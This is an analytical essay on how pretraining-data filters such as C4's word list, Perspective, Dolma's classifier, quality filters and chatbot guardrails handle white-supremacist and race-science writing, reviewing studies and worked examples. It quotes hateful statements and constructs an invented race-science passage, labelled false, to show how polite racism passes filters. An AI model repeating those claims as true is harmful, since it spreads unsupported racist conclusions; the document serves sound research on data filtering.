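Many dataset builders have since moved to classifiers. Dolma's builders used one for hate and another for sexual content, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). DeepMind filtered the data for its Gopher model with Google's SafeSearch, which mainly detects pornography. Word lists are still in use, though. *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a Dutch model, reports dropping every page with a word such as "idioot" (idiot) or "zak", which usually means a bag but can be an insult. The paper defends the strict list as a way to get high-quality text and mentions plans to add automatic classification later.

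Ngo and colleagues tried a method that depends less on particular words. They wrote short statements of the views they wanted to exclude, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." A language model then estimated how likely each statement was to follow the opening of a page. Human readers judged 9.4% of the top-scoring tenth of pages harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But 83% of the top tenth were harmless, so the team set a much stricter threshold for removal. The method can in principle catch a politely worded page if the statement would follow naturally from its argument.

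For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues retested several of C4's rules by training models on the filtered text, but they do not name the word list among those rules. They kept the rules against curly brackets and placeholder text but rejected the punctuation rule because it removed about 30% of all tokens. A Stormfront thread that lost most of its lines in C4 could therefore enter FineWeb nearly whole.

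## Several filters tested on the same text

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 each ran several filters on the same Common Crawl text, and the filters often disagreed. Two toxicity classifiers agreed on only about a quarter of the sentences that either flagged. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters had marked as harmful. Much of this disagreement comes from how the classifiers were trained.

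### How a toxicity classifier learns

Several widely used classifiers were trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. For *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, an early release of this data, several crowd workers marked each of more than 100,000 comments as toxic or healthy. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, later published comments with six labels each. According to Hugging Face's description of the data, each label records with a 0 or 1 whether the comment is toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards an identity.

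A program then adjusts a model until its scores match the labels as well as possible. Dolma's builders used fastText, which is simple enough to write down. In its basic form it learns a weight w for every word, averages the weights of the n words in a text, and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\bar{w})}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

Here b is a constant that the program also learns. A word that occurs mostly in toxic comments gets a high weight, whatever it means. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how this went wrong with Perspective, a more complex model. Most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, so harmless comments with the same words also got high scores. For example, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

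Averaging also means that one slur in a long article barely changes the score. Dolma's builders avoided this by scoring each sentence separately, with one classifier for hate and another for sexual content. They deleted sentences that scored above 0.4, which removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, according to *Dolma*. A threshold of 0.0004 would have removed 29% to 35%. Small test models generally did better with the stricter threshold, but the builders chose the looser one because they needed the text. Unlike C4's word list, this method keeps the rest of the page.

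Jigsaw's labels also influence other companies' filters. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples to imitate Perspective. Its builders tested it by comparing its scores with Perspective's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents, so a mistake that both models made would have counted as a success.

### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the people who labelled the training comments used a looser rule, under which either rudeness or the likely effect on readers was enough for a toxic label. Hartmann and colleagues also found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 29 of which used it to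 filter training data.

Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose, as *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports. The scores are easy to misread, because Jigsaw scaled them to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a score s really were the probability of toxicity in such a collection. In a crawl where the toxic share is π, the probability becomes

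$$P = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If 1% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.8 has only about a 4% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.99 has a 50% chance.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 80 words, and that the limit was not in its published documentation. A builder who submitted a whole column from VDARE would have got a score for only the opening paragraph.

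Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a test set built by Gehman and colleagues, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Two corpora filtered at the same threshold in different years may therefore have lost different text. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun an old filter. Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that researchers can at least compare later classifiers with it.

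### How a quality filter learns

Quality filters often use the same software, but their builders label training pages by source instead of judging each one. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to label the whole reference set as good and a set of ordinary crawled pages as bad, train fastText on both, and keep the top-scoring pages, up to a chosen percentage of the crawl. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes one such classifier, trained on 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half bad.

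People who build a reference set from Reddit usually rely on votes, as with OpenWebText. Another popular set consists of high-scoring posts from a forum where users ask for simple explanations of complicated things.

Hateful pages are rare among the classifier's bad examples. At the rate Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for Dolma, 50,000 crawled pages would include about 25 extremist or hateful ones. The rest would be shops, menus, blogs and other pages, so the classifier mostly learns to distinguish encyclopedia text from pages like these.

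A classifier used as a filter can also learn unintended preferences. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes one that favoured short texts. The paper also argues that such filters work by discarding the worst pages, and that the pages they keep do not especially resemble the reference set.

### What 55 technical reports disclose

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods for filtering harmful text into eight kinds. These include the domain blocklists, word lists and classifiers already described, as well as using only trusted sources and having people review the data. Their only example of a model that used a domain blocklist was Falcon, which was trained on RefinedWeb.

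Many newer reports disclose little about filtering. Those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and seven other models or model families mention no filtering method, although their developers may well have used one. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without naming them. Stranisci and Hardmeier think developers lost interest in filtering and turned to correcting models after pretraining. They also credit *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with an earlier period of openness, but their main example, C4, is two years older than that paper.

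### Seven filters on the same sentences

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, taken from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. A program found the names of people in each document and matched them with Wikidata, a public database, to get their gender and origin. This produced an average of 128,025 mentions per sample. The "post-colonial" group includes people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

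The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. The Hatebase list is a version that other researchers had refined, and profanity-check is a free classifier that EleutherAI used on the Pile.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
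| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality filter trained on OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

All three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. The quality filters, which were not designed to find hate, removed between 11% and 45%.

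Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove women at a higher rate than men. The gap is clear for C4's list, Dolma's classifier and profanity-check, but Perspective's rates are almost equal, and the Hatebase list removed post-colonial men slightly more often than Western women. Pornography explains some of the gap. Among the Western women whom these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text.

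The test covers only people whom Wikidata lists by name. It would include a sentence about Charles Murray, but not one that compares the average IQ of two races without naming anyone.

### Where the filters disagree

Filters could remove different amounts of text simply because some are stricter. A stricter filter would then flag every sentence that a more lenient one flags. Perspective fits this pattern fairly well. It flagged 459 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of them.

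Profanity-check flagged 2,155 sentences and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Roughly 3,860 sentences were flagged by at least one of the two, but only about 950 were flagged by both, or 35.8% of those flagged by Dolma's classifier. Although Dolma's classifier flagged more sentences overall, it missed about 1,200 that profanity-check flagged, so the two classifiers must be responding to different things.

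The word lists differ even more visibly. The five most frequent terms from C4's list were all sexual or crude words for body parts. The top five from the Hatebase list were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "of white" and a slur for lesbians. Unlike C4's list, the Hatebase list would remove some sentences from a politely worded American Renaissance essay about "blacks". It would also remove sentences from histories of slavery and, because it includes "married to", from many biographies.

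### Quality as a poor stand-in for safety

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether a quality filter makes a separate toxicity filter unnecessary. They counted how many of the sentences flagged by the word lists and toxicity classifiers each quality filter kept. The filter trained on Wikipedia, which contains little abuse, kept about 90% of the flagged sentences, compared with 85% of all sentences. (The published paper gives 90.5% in a table and 93.5% in the text.) The filter trained on OpenWebText kept 69.3% of the flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences.

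So both filters made the flagged sentences more common in the remaining text. Going by the table's figure, their share of the text rises by a factor of 0.905/0.85, or about 1.06, with the Wikipedia filter and 0.693/0.55, or 1.26, with the OpenWebText filter. If 1% of sentences had been harmful before the OpenWebText filter was applied, 1.26% would be harmful afterwards.

These figures reflect sexual vocabulary more than racist writing. Judging by the removal rates in the table, C4's word list accounts for roughly two-thirds or more of the flagged mentions. A film magazine that uses the word "sex" would count as harmful here, though there is good reason for a quality filter to keep it.

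Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Dolma* reports that the corpus's filters for quality, harmful content and duplicates overlapped very little in the text they removed, which surprised its builders. One of Luccioni and Viviano's hate-speech detectors flagged well-written pages about as often as badly written ones. A filter that mainly rejects shops and menus is unlikely to remove a white-supremacist essay written in clean paragraphs.

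### Sixteen filters and African American Language

Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list removed a far larger share of pages in African American English than of other pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) checked whether newer filters have the same bias by testing 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web text. They used a dialect model to select two equal-sized groups of pages, one rated at least 80% likely to be in African American Language (their term for African American English) and the other at least 80% likely to be in the English of white Americans. They then compared each filter's average scores for the two groups.

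The sixteen filters tested included Dolma's toxicity classifier. Thirteen of the sixteen gave lower scores to the African American pages and so would be more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters with Wikipedia in their reference sets, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any African American Language.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because many of the pages were probably not in African American Language. Deas and colleagues used the same dialect model as Dodge and colleagues, which was trained on tweets. They asked three native speakers to read pages from C4 that the model had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the pages that the model rated at least 90% likely to be in it. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A quality filter should give such lists low scores, so they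 could explain part of the gap if RedPajama-v2 has as many of them as C4.

The comparison also covered more than 200,000 pages, enough to make a very small difference statistically significant. It concerns average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages a builder would lose at any given threshold.

A second test used transcripts of recorded conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets, which the team could be surer of. Twelve of the filters rated the tweets above the lyrics, and eleven rated the transcripts highest, but few websites publish such transcripts. The test had no matching texts by white speakers, so it can't show whether the filters favor one group over the other.

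Deas and colleagues found very little of the dialect in the corpora themselves. The dialect model assigned 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2 to it, compared with 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational. Some of this 200-fold difference could again come from discarded keyword lists.

### Pretraining filters and chatbot guardrails

Companies also filter chatbot conversations with guardrails, which are models that check what users type and what the chatbot answers. In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared three guardrails with four pretraining filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which other researchers had released with a safety benchmark. The filters were C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained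 on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

The text came from 102,727 Common Crawl documents. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences, and the team compared these with 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of sentences on which two systems agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

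C4's word list had a kappa of about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Surprisingly, a word list from a stock-photo company's search box came closer to a modern guardrail than a trained hate classifier did, probably because the list and the guardrails all react to sexual text. The guardrails also disagreed with one another. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with them.

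Stranisci and colleagues report that the filters flag mentions of some groups far more than others. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, C4's word list flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% for others, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans. These percentages are so high because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how likely the list is to remove an ordinary sentence about a woman. The seven-filter benchmark is better evidence of that because it counted all mentions. Its highest figure for women with C4's list was 4.2%.

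Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. The team treats these as harmful text that the filters missed. But MD-Judge makes mistakes too, and human readers usually disagreed with the guardrails.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The team had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these figures would probably be lower for a random selection. The two students disagreed on 15% of their decisions.

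One sentence from this set could have come from VDARE. It accuses the Democrats of letting in huge numbers of foreigners, under the guise of asylum, to gain voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the four filters did. A student wanted to keep it because removing it would lose a political point of view. The team recorded the same kind of reason for 54 sentences, while the students marked only 14 for removal as hate speech or discrimination. Someone trying to exclude white-nationalist writing from a corpus might well have removed more.

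### Recall on race-science sites

These tests measured which people and dialects the filters remove. None measured recall on race-science sites (the share of targeted pages that a filter catches), and their random samples probably contained too few pages from those sites to do so. At the rate estimated for Dolma, each of Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples would include about 50 extremist or hateful documents, and perhaps no race science.

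To test recall, researchers could take 200 articles from American Renaissance, VDARE and *Mankind Quarterly*, have readers confirm that each one argues for a ranking of races, and run all seven filters on them. If a filter caught half of the articles, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish a filter that catches most race science from one that catches almost none.

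## Why polite race-science writing passes the filters

Word lists and toxicity classifiers mainly flag rude language, and white supremacists often write without it. A journal article can rank races by intelligence in neutral academic prose. Researchers have compared white supremacists' vocabulary with other people's and checked which hostile comments a detector misses, but nobody appears to have run the filters on a set of race-science articles. The claim that such articles pass more easily than abusive posts is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one.

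### How white supremacists write

Hemphill's *Very Fine People* (2022), a study for the Anti-Defamation League, compared white supremacists' posts with ordinary ones. The white-supremacist sample had 274,668 posts from Stormfront and 755,807 tweets from 2,237 accounts. The accounts came from an earlier census of the alt-right, a label that some white supremacists adopted to seem less extreme. The ordinary sample had 509,982 comments from r/all, a Reddit feed of popular posts. All the text dated from 2015 to 2021.

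Swear words were typical of Reddit and rare on Stormfront, where racial slurs also appeared in only a handful of posts. Stormfront stood out for how often its members named racial groups. Hemphill gives these rates per 100,000 posts:

| Word | Stormfront | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| white | 19,346 | 654 |
| whites | 6,181 | 35 |
| Jews | 4,794 | 12 |
| Blacks | 2,529 | 34 |
| Holocaust | 1,166 | 13 |

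White supremacists tended to write "Blacks" where ordinary users wrote "Black people". They also put "white" in front of nouns that rarely take it, as in "white genocide" and "white decline". They did not seem to use code. Earlier research had found racists replacing the names of groups with harmless words, such as "Skittle" for Muslims, but "Skittle" did not occur in the Stormfront posts.

A banned-word list can't make much use of this vocabulary. A rule against "whites" would catch only 6% of the Stormfront posts, and it would also remove recipes that mention egg whites. Some software also reduces "Blacks" to its root form, "Black", before a classifier can use the plural as a clue.

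The sample may overstate how polite the movement is. Stormfront's own rules discouraged slurs, and the sample did not include 4chan, where users post them routinely. Hemphill thinks it unlikely that Twitter had already deleted the ruder tweets. But Hemphill could retrieve only 8% of the 27,895 accounts in the census, and Twitter did not make clear why the rest were unavailable. If it had suspended some of them, the remaining accounts were probably politer than the movement as a whole.

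Hemphill also trained a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word or two-word phrase a weight, to tell Stormfront posts from Reddit comments. It was right 91% of the time, and "anti-white" was the strongest sign of Stormfront. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the website rather than the ideology. In a separate list of the words that best distinguish the two sites, the Stormfront words include "youtubeame", which looks like leftover text from embedded videos. The Reddit words include "please", "questions" and "automatically", which could come from a moderation program's standard message.

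The model also had an easy task, because people on r/all mostly talk about things like games and films. It never had to separate white supremacists from other people who write about race. Even 91% is too low for filtering a web crawl. If the model were wrong 9% of the time on both kinds of text, and one page in 2,000 were a target, the number of harmless pages it removed for each target would be

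$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.9995}{0.91 \times 0.0005} \approx 200$$

### A classifier trained on white-supremacist sites

In *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*, Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023) made their model's task harder by choosing better counterexamples. They gathered 4.3 million posts and other texts from white-supremacist sources, including Stormfront, 4chan, the Daily Stormer and American Renaissance. They labelled each text by its source, without reading it.

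Labeling texts by their source is often inaccurate, since people on Stormfront also discuss computers. The team therefore left out off-topic sections where it could. It also removed posts of ten words or fewer. A program sorted the rest into 30 topics, and one researcher read 20 posts from each. The team kept the six most ideological topics, which concerned antisemitism, anti-Black racism, European politics and Nazism. After further sampling, 118,842 texts remained.

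The first set of counterexamples had 159,019 neutral texts of similar kinds and on similar topics, such as American news articles and comments from Reddit's politics forum. The second had 87,807 anti-racist texts, including comments from r/BlackLivesMatter, tweets by anti-racist organisations and blog posts.

Hemphill's word rates help explain why the anti-racist texts matter. In one simple kind of classifier, called naive Bayes, the weight of a word depends on how common it is in the target texts and in the counterexamples:

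$$w = \ln \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{other}}}$$

"Whites" occurs in 6.181% of Stormfront posts and 0.035% of Reddit comments, so its weight, the natural log of the ratio between them, is about 5.2. If we replaced half of the Reddit comments with anti-racist texts, and 3% of those contained "whites", the word's rate in the counterexamples would rise to about 1.5% and its weight would fall to 1.4. The classifier would then have to rely more on words that only white supremacists use. Yoder and colleagues used DistilBERT, a neural network that considers context, but such models can also learn to treat any mention of a minority as hateful.

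The team tested for this with 762 sentences from HateCheck, a test set by other researchers. The sentences mention minorities without hatred, and some quote a hateful remark to reject it. A model trained with only neutral counterexamples classified 60.5% of them correctly. Adding anti-racist texts to the counterexamples raised this to 69.2%. The better model still labelled nearly a third of these harmless sentences, about 235, as white supremacist.

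Yoder and colleagues then tried the classifier on texts that people had labelled by hand. They did not report accuracy, because the share of white-supremacist texts ranged from 2% in one test set to 92% in another. They used a measure called ROC AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random white-supremacist text above a random other text. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. No model in this table had trained on the labelled data from the set in question:

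| Labels used in training | Tweets, 55% white supremacist | Forum posts, 7% | Tweets, 2% | Offline propaganda, 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 55.2 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 68.5 |
| By source | 71.0 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Both | 70.0 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 89.2 |

Offline propaganda is the best test of an unseen source, because the source-labelled training data also included tweets and 4chan posts. Source labels made the largest difference there, raising the score from 68.5 to 89.2 when combined with hand labels. The weak results on tweets in the first column may reflect the labels as much as the models, because the people who labelled those tweets barely agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.11).

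The anti-racist texts made the model fairer to people who write about minorities but slightly worse at finding white supremacism. Its average score across the four test sets fell from 84.3 to 82.8.

Yoder and colleagues wanted their classifier to detect more than hate speech, which usually means attacks on a group. They paraphrase a Stormfront user who advised others to avoid moderation on other platforms by writing about preserving the white race without degrading any other. Their definition of what to detect includes the belief that racial hierarchies are fixed, which would cover much of race science. But the test sets consisted of tweets, forum posts and quotations from propaganda, so the results don't show how well the classifier would do on a full article from American Renaissance, even though the site was among its training sources.

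### What Perspective misses

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. They sorted comments on which participants and Perspective disagreed. Profanity accounted for 82% of the comments that Perspective scored high for toxicity but people rarely found toxic, including a mild joke that began with "Damn".

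Perspective's misses were different. The largest group, 39% of them, were attacks on people for their identity, and another 17% were political attacks. One missed text complained sarcastically that fighting racism means "letting coloured people get away with crimes". Another described gassing people with car exhaust in the tone of a household tip. These percentages cover only the misses, so they don't measure what share of all identity attacks Perspective failed to catch.

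*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compares Perspective's scores with racism ratings from people who also answered questions about their own beliefs. For posts hostile to Black people, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs and 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The paper concludes that Perspective underrates such posts much as people with more racist beliefs do, though both correlations are weak.

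In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. It rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Earlier research had described mock insults as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility, and Perspective often failed to detect when an offensive word had a different meaning in their speech. The comparison doesn't show how Perspective scored the white nationalists' most hostile tweets. White nationalists who wanted to stay on Twitter also had a reason to moderate their language.

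Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to any mention of race. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in 2017 "I am a white woman" scored 0.77 and "I am a black woman" scored 0.85. Those versions might have flagged a courteous essay on racial differences, along with a great deal of harmless writing about race. By 2020, after much criticism, Perspective had improved considerably and flagged less of the harmless writing, but the change probably also made polite racism harder to catch.

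A small experiment with a later version fits this explanation. *The Google Perspective API and minority discrimination*, an undated project page, reports scores for about 25,000 tweets from each of four social movements. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective marked 26% of the tweets with LGBTQ hashtags as toxic and 3.5% of those with anti-racist hashtags. In all four sets, the words most typical of high-scoring tweets were mainly swear words, slurs and sexual terms. Evidently, writing about race was no longer enough to get a high score.

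Some researchers also use Perspective to choose the texts they study. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) cites four papers that selected particularly toxic texts by requiring a score of at least 0.8 for severe toxicity. Such a threshold probably excludes most polite racism before anyone reads it, so a study that uses it can make hateful writing seem ruder than it is.

### One claim in two passages

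*Critical Perspectives* (2023), a paper on a benchmark that exposes weaknesses in Perspective, has among its example sentences "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact." Race science makes the same kind of claim about races, often in more formal language. To see what the filters do with it, take two invented passages of 25 words each. The first is a forum post that uses a slur for Black people, swears twice and says they are too stupid for school to help. The second could be the conclusion of a journal article:

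Polite race-science writing can pass filters because many of them screen for offensive words or a hostile tone, not for false claims. The C4 dataset, for example, dropped pages that contained any word on a blocklist of obscene terms and slurs. That filter would not catch an invented passage such as "Mean test scores differ between Black and white samples. We conclude that the difference is mostly genetic and that better schooling would not close it." A toxicity classifier may also miss the passage because it contains no insults or threats, and a quality classifier may favor it because it reads like a journal abstract. Yet its conclusion is racist and unsupported, since a difference in mean scores is not evidence of a genetic cause and the groups differ in schooling, wealth and exposure to discrimination.

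Both passages present Black people as less intelligent by nature, a ranking that geneticists' professional bodies reject.

A domain blocklist removes either passage if the list includes the site it came from. The usual list covers few racist sites, so both passages would probably get through unless they came from a notorious one.

C4's word list removes the forum post for its swearing, even if the slur is not one of the few the list includes. The journal passage contains no banned word, but C4 would still remove the page if the word "sex" appeared elsewhere in the article. The Hatebase list would flag the passage if it contained the word "blacks".

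For the toxicity classifier, take a simple word-averaging model like the one behind Dolma's filter. Suppose its constant is −4, the three abusive words in the forum post have weights of 50 each, "Black" and "white" have weights of 5, and every other word has a weight of 0. The average weight is 150/25 = 6 for the forum post and 10/25 = 0.4 for the journal passage, which gives these scores:

$$s_{\text{post}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-4+6)}} \approx 0.88, \qquad s_{\text{journal}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-4+0.4)}} \approx 0.03$$

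Dolma's threshold was 0.4, so the filter would delete the post and keep the journal passage. The passage would reach 0.4 only if "Black" and "white" had weights of about 45 each, nearly as high as the slur's. With those weights, a classifier that ignored capital letters would also delete a 25-word caption about a black and white photograph.

Scoring each sentence separately, as was done for Dolma, makes the journal passage even more likely to pass the filter. The passage's first sentence mentions two races without ranking them, and its second attributes a difference to genes without mentioning a race, so the classifier never scores the whole claim at once.

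If one word is moved, so that the second sentence ends "the difference is not mostly genetic and that better schooling would close it", the passage makes the opposite claim with the same 25 words. A classifier that only averages single words has to give both versions the same score, so no threshold can remove the claim and keep the rebuttal. Builders can add pairs of neighbouring words, but pairs such as "not close" and "not mostly" occur in all kinds of writing and are weak evidence of racism. Perspective is more complex and can take word order into account, but it was trained on people's judgments of how rude a comment was, and neither version is rude.

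A quality filter trained on Wikipedia would probably keep the journal passage, because its vocabulary is closer to an encyclopedia's than to an online shop's. It might keep the forum post too, since the Wikipedia-trained filter in Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark kept most of the sentences that other filters had flagged.

A page has to pass every filter a builder uses, so the forum post is unlikely to pass if those filters include a word list or a toxicity classifier. The journal passage could pass all four filters, and a blocklist that names its site is the most reliable way to stop it.

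### Language models as detectors

A modern language model can easily tell the claim from its rebuttal. Recent tests also suggest that such models catch some polite hostility that older filters miss. Examples are Michelle Malkin's talk defending wartime internment and the sentence about asylum and Democratic votes that only the guardrails flagged in the June 2026 comparison. Current detectors may therefore not all share Perspective's weakness.

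Language models make other mistakes. In Mendu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o missed many hateful pages and often misjudged reports of someone else's hateful statements. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes a study by two doctoral students there, Dorn and Kezar, in which language models routinely labelled reclaimed slurs as harmful when queer and non-binary people used them. Dias Oliva and colleagues had found the same kind of error in Perspective three years earlier.

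Whether a model flags race science depends as much on its instructions as on the model itself. Under the definitions of extremism that Nikolaev and Mattheis used, a model could correctly answer "no" for the journal passage, because the passage makes a false claim about a group without calling for any action. To find race science, someone building a filter would have to ask the model whether the text argues that some races are less intelligent by nature. No published test appears to have used that question on a set of race-science articles.

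The computing required is another obstacle. Training a model on a text takes roughly three times as much computing as having the same model read it, because adjusting the model takes about twice as much as reading. Checking a whole corpus with a model as large as the one being trained would therefore add about a third to the computing needed for training. Builders can reduce this by having a large model label a sample and training a small classifier to imitate it, but the small classifier may rely on vocabulary and fail to distinguish a claim from its rebuttal.

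The large model would need less computation if it read only pages that mention race together with intelligence or genes, which a word search could find. If 1% of the corpus matched, the extra computation would fall to about a third of 1%. Hemphill did not find code words on Stormfront, which is encouraging because a word search works best when writers use ordinary names for groups. Writers in race-science journals have even less reason to use code, because they want other researchers to find their papers.

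### From forums to race-science blogs

Hemphill showed that Stormfront members swear less than Reddit users, and Kumar and colleagues showed that many of Perspective's misses are attacks on groups. Neither study examined hereditarian blogs or journals. We can conclude that those pass the filters more easily only if we assume that their writers are at least as restrained as Stormfront members. That is very likely for papers with abstracts and reference lists but less certain for blogs, particularly when Common Crawl has saved readers' comments along with the article.

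C4's word list would also remove some restrained writing by accident, such as pages that compare the sexual behaviour and anatomy of different races. Most of the detector tests used short comments, tweets or single sentences, so their results may not hold for essays of thousands of words.

There is little direct evidence about actual pages. C4 contains more text from VDARE than from Stormfront, but the crawler may have fetched more of VDARE. Malkin's talk and a column advertising a book with a preface on VDARE both passed Dolma's filters, but two documents are too few to estimate a pass rate, and both are political commentary rather than race science. Yoder and colleagues collected thousands of articles from the Daily Stormer and American Renaissance to train a classifier. Running C4's or Dolma's filters on those articles would have given a pass rate for each site, but the researchers did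 not report such a test.

Polite race science almost certainly passes word lists and toxicity classifiers more often than abusive posts do, because those filters remove abuse. It is less clear whether it passes more often than an average web page. A quality filter might favour it over shop pages and menus, but a word list might remove more of it because academic papers are long and often mention sex. No one has published figures for either comparison.

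### Advocacy, rebuttals and histories

A filter strict enough to catch the journal passage may also catch writing that argues against it. The American Society of Human Genetics' statement against claims of racial superiority uses much the same vocabulary as those claims. A critical review of *The Bell Curve* has to explain the book's argument before answering it, and a history of eugenics may quote eugenicists for pages. Genetics papers that compare populations use words such as "ancestry" and "heritability", which also appear in *Mankind Quarterly*.

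Measured error rates suggest that a filter could remove more discussion of race science than advocacy of it. In FineWeb, Mendu and colleagues found about twelve pages that discussed hate or violence for every page that promoted it. Suppose the ratio is the same for race science, and a corpus has 1,000 pages of advocacy and 12,000 pages of discussion. Suppose also that a filter catches 80% of the advocacy and wrongly removes 31% of the discussion, the error rate of Yoder and colleagues' better model on the HateCheck sentences. The filter would remove 800 pages of advocacy and about 3,700 pages of discussion, a ratio of more than four pages of discussion to one of advocacy.

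HateCheck uses deliberately difficult sentences, so the error rate on ordinary histories and genetics papers could be much lower. But long quotations from racist writers are difficult too. According to the Perspective project page, which summarises earlier research with HateCheck, Perspective struggled most with restated hostile language, such as quotations and negated statements, and rebuttals contain many of both.

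A recall test on race-science articles should include an equal number of rebuttals of similar length. A filter that removed 80% of the articles and 70% of the rebuttals would mostly be detecting the subject, while one that removed 80% of the articles and 10% of the rebuttals would be detecting something closer to advocacy. Testing only the articles would show 80% recall for both filters.

People would also have to agree on which pages belong in each set. A paper that tests a genetic explanation for a gap in test scores and reports some support for it might look like advocacy to one reader and ordinary research to another. *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests that raters' own beliefs affect such judgments. The labellers who could hardly agree about white supremacism in tweets had no statistical analysis to assess, although they also had less context than a longer text provides. Builders could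 reduce the disagreement by asking narrower questions, such as whether the author concludes that one race is less intelligent for genetic reasons.

Judging whole sites could help where single pages are ambiguous. With the same invented error rates, the filter would flag about 80 of 100 pages about race on a site that promotes race science, and about 31 of 100 on a site that debunks it. If the errors were independent, chance would usually move each number by only four or five, so a cut-off of 55 would almost always separate the two sites. Errors cluster, though, because a site that quotes racist authors in one article probably does so in others. A person could check the sites above the cut-off and add those that promote race science to a blocklist. The approach wouldn't work for Substack as a whole or for a newspaper's comment section, where advocates and critics share a domain.

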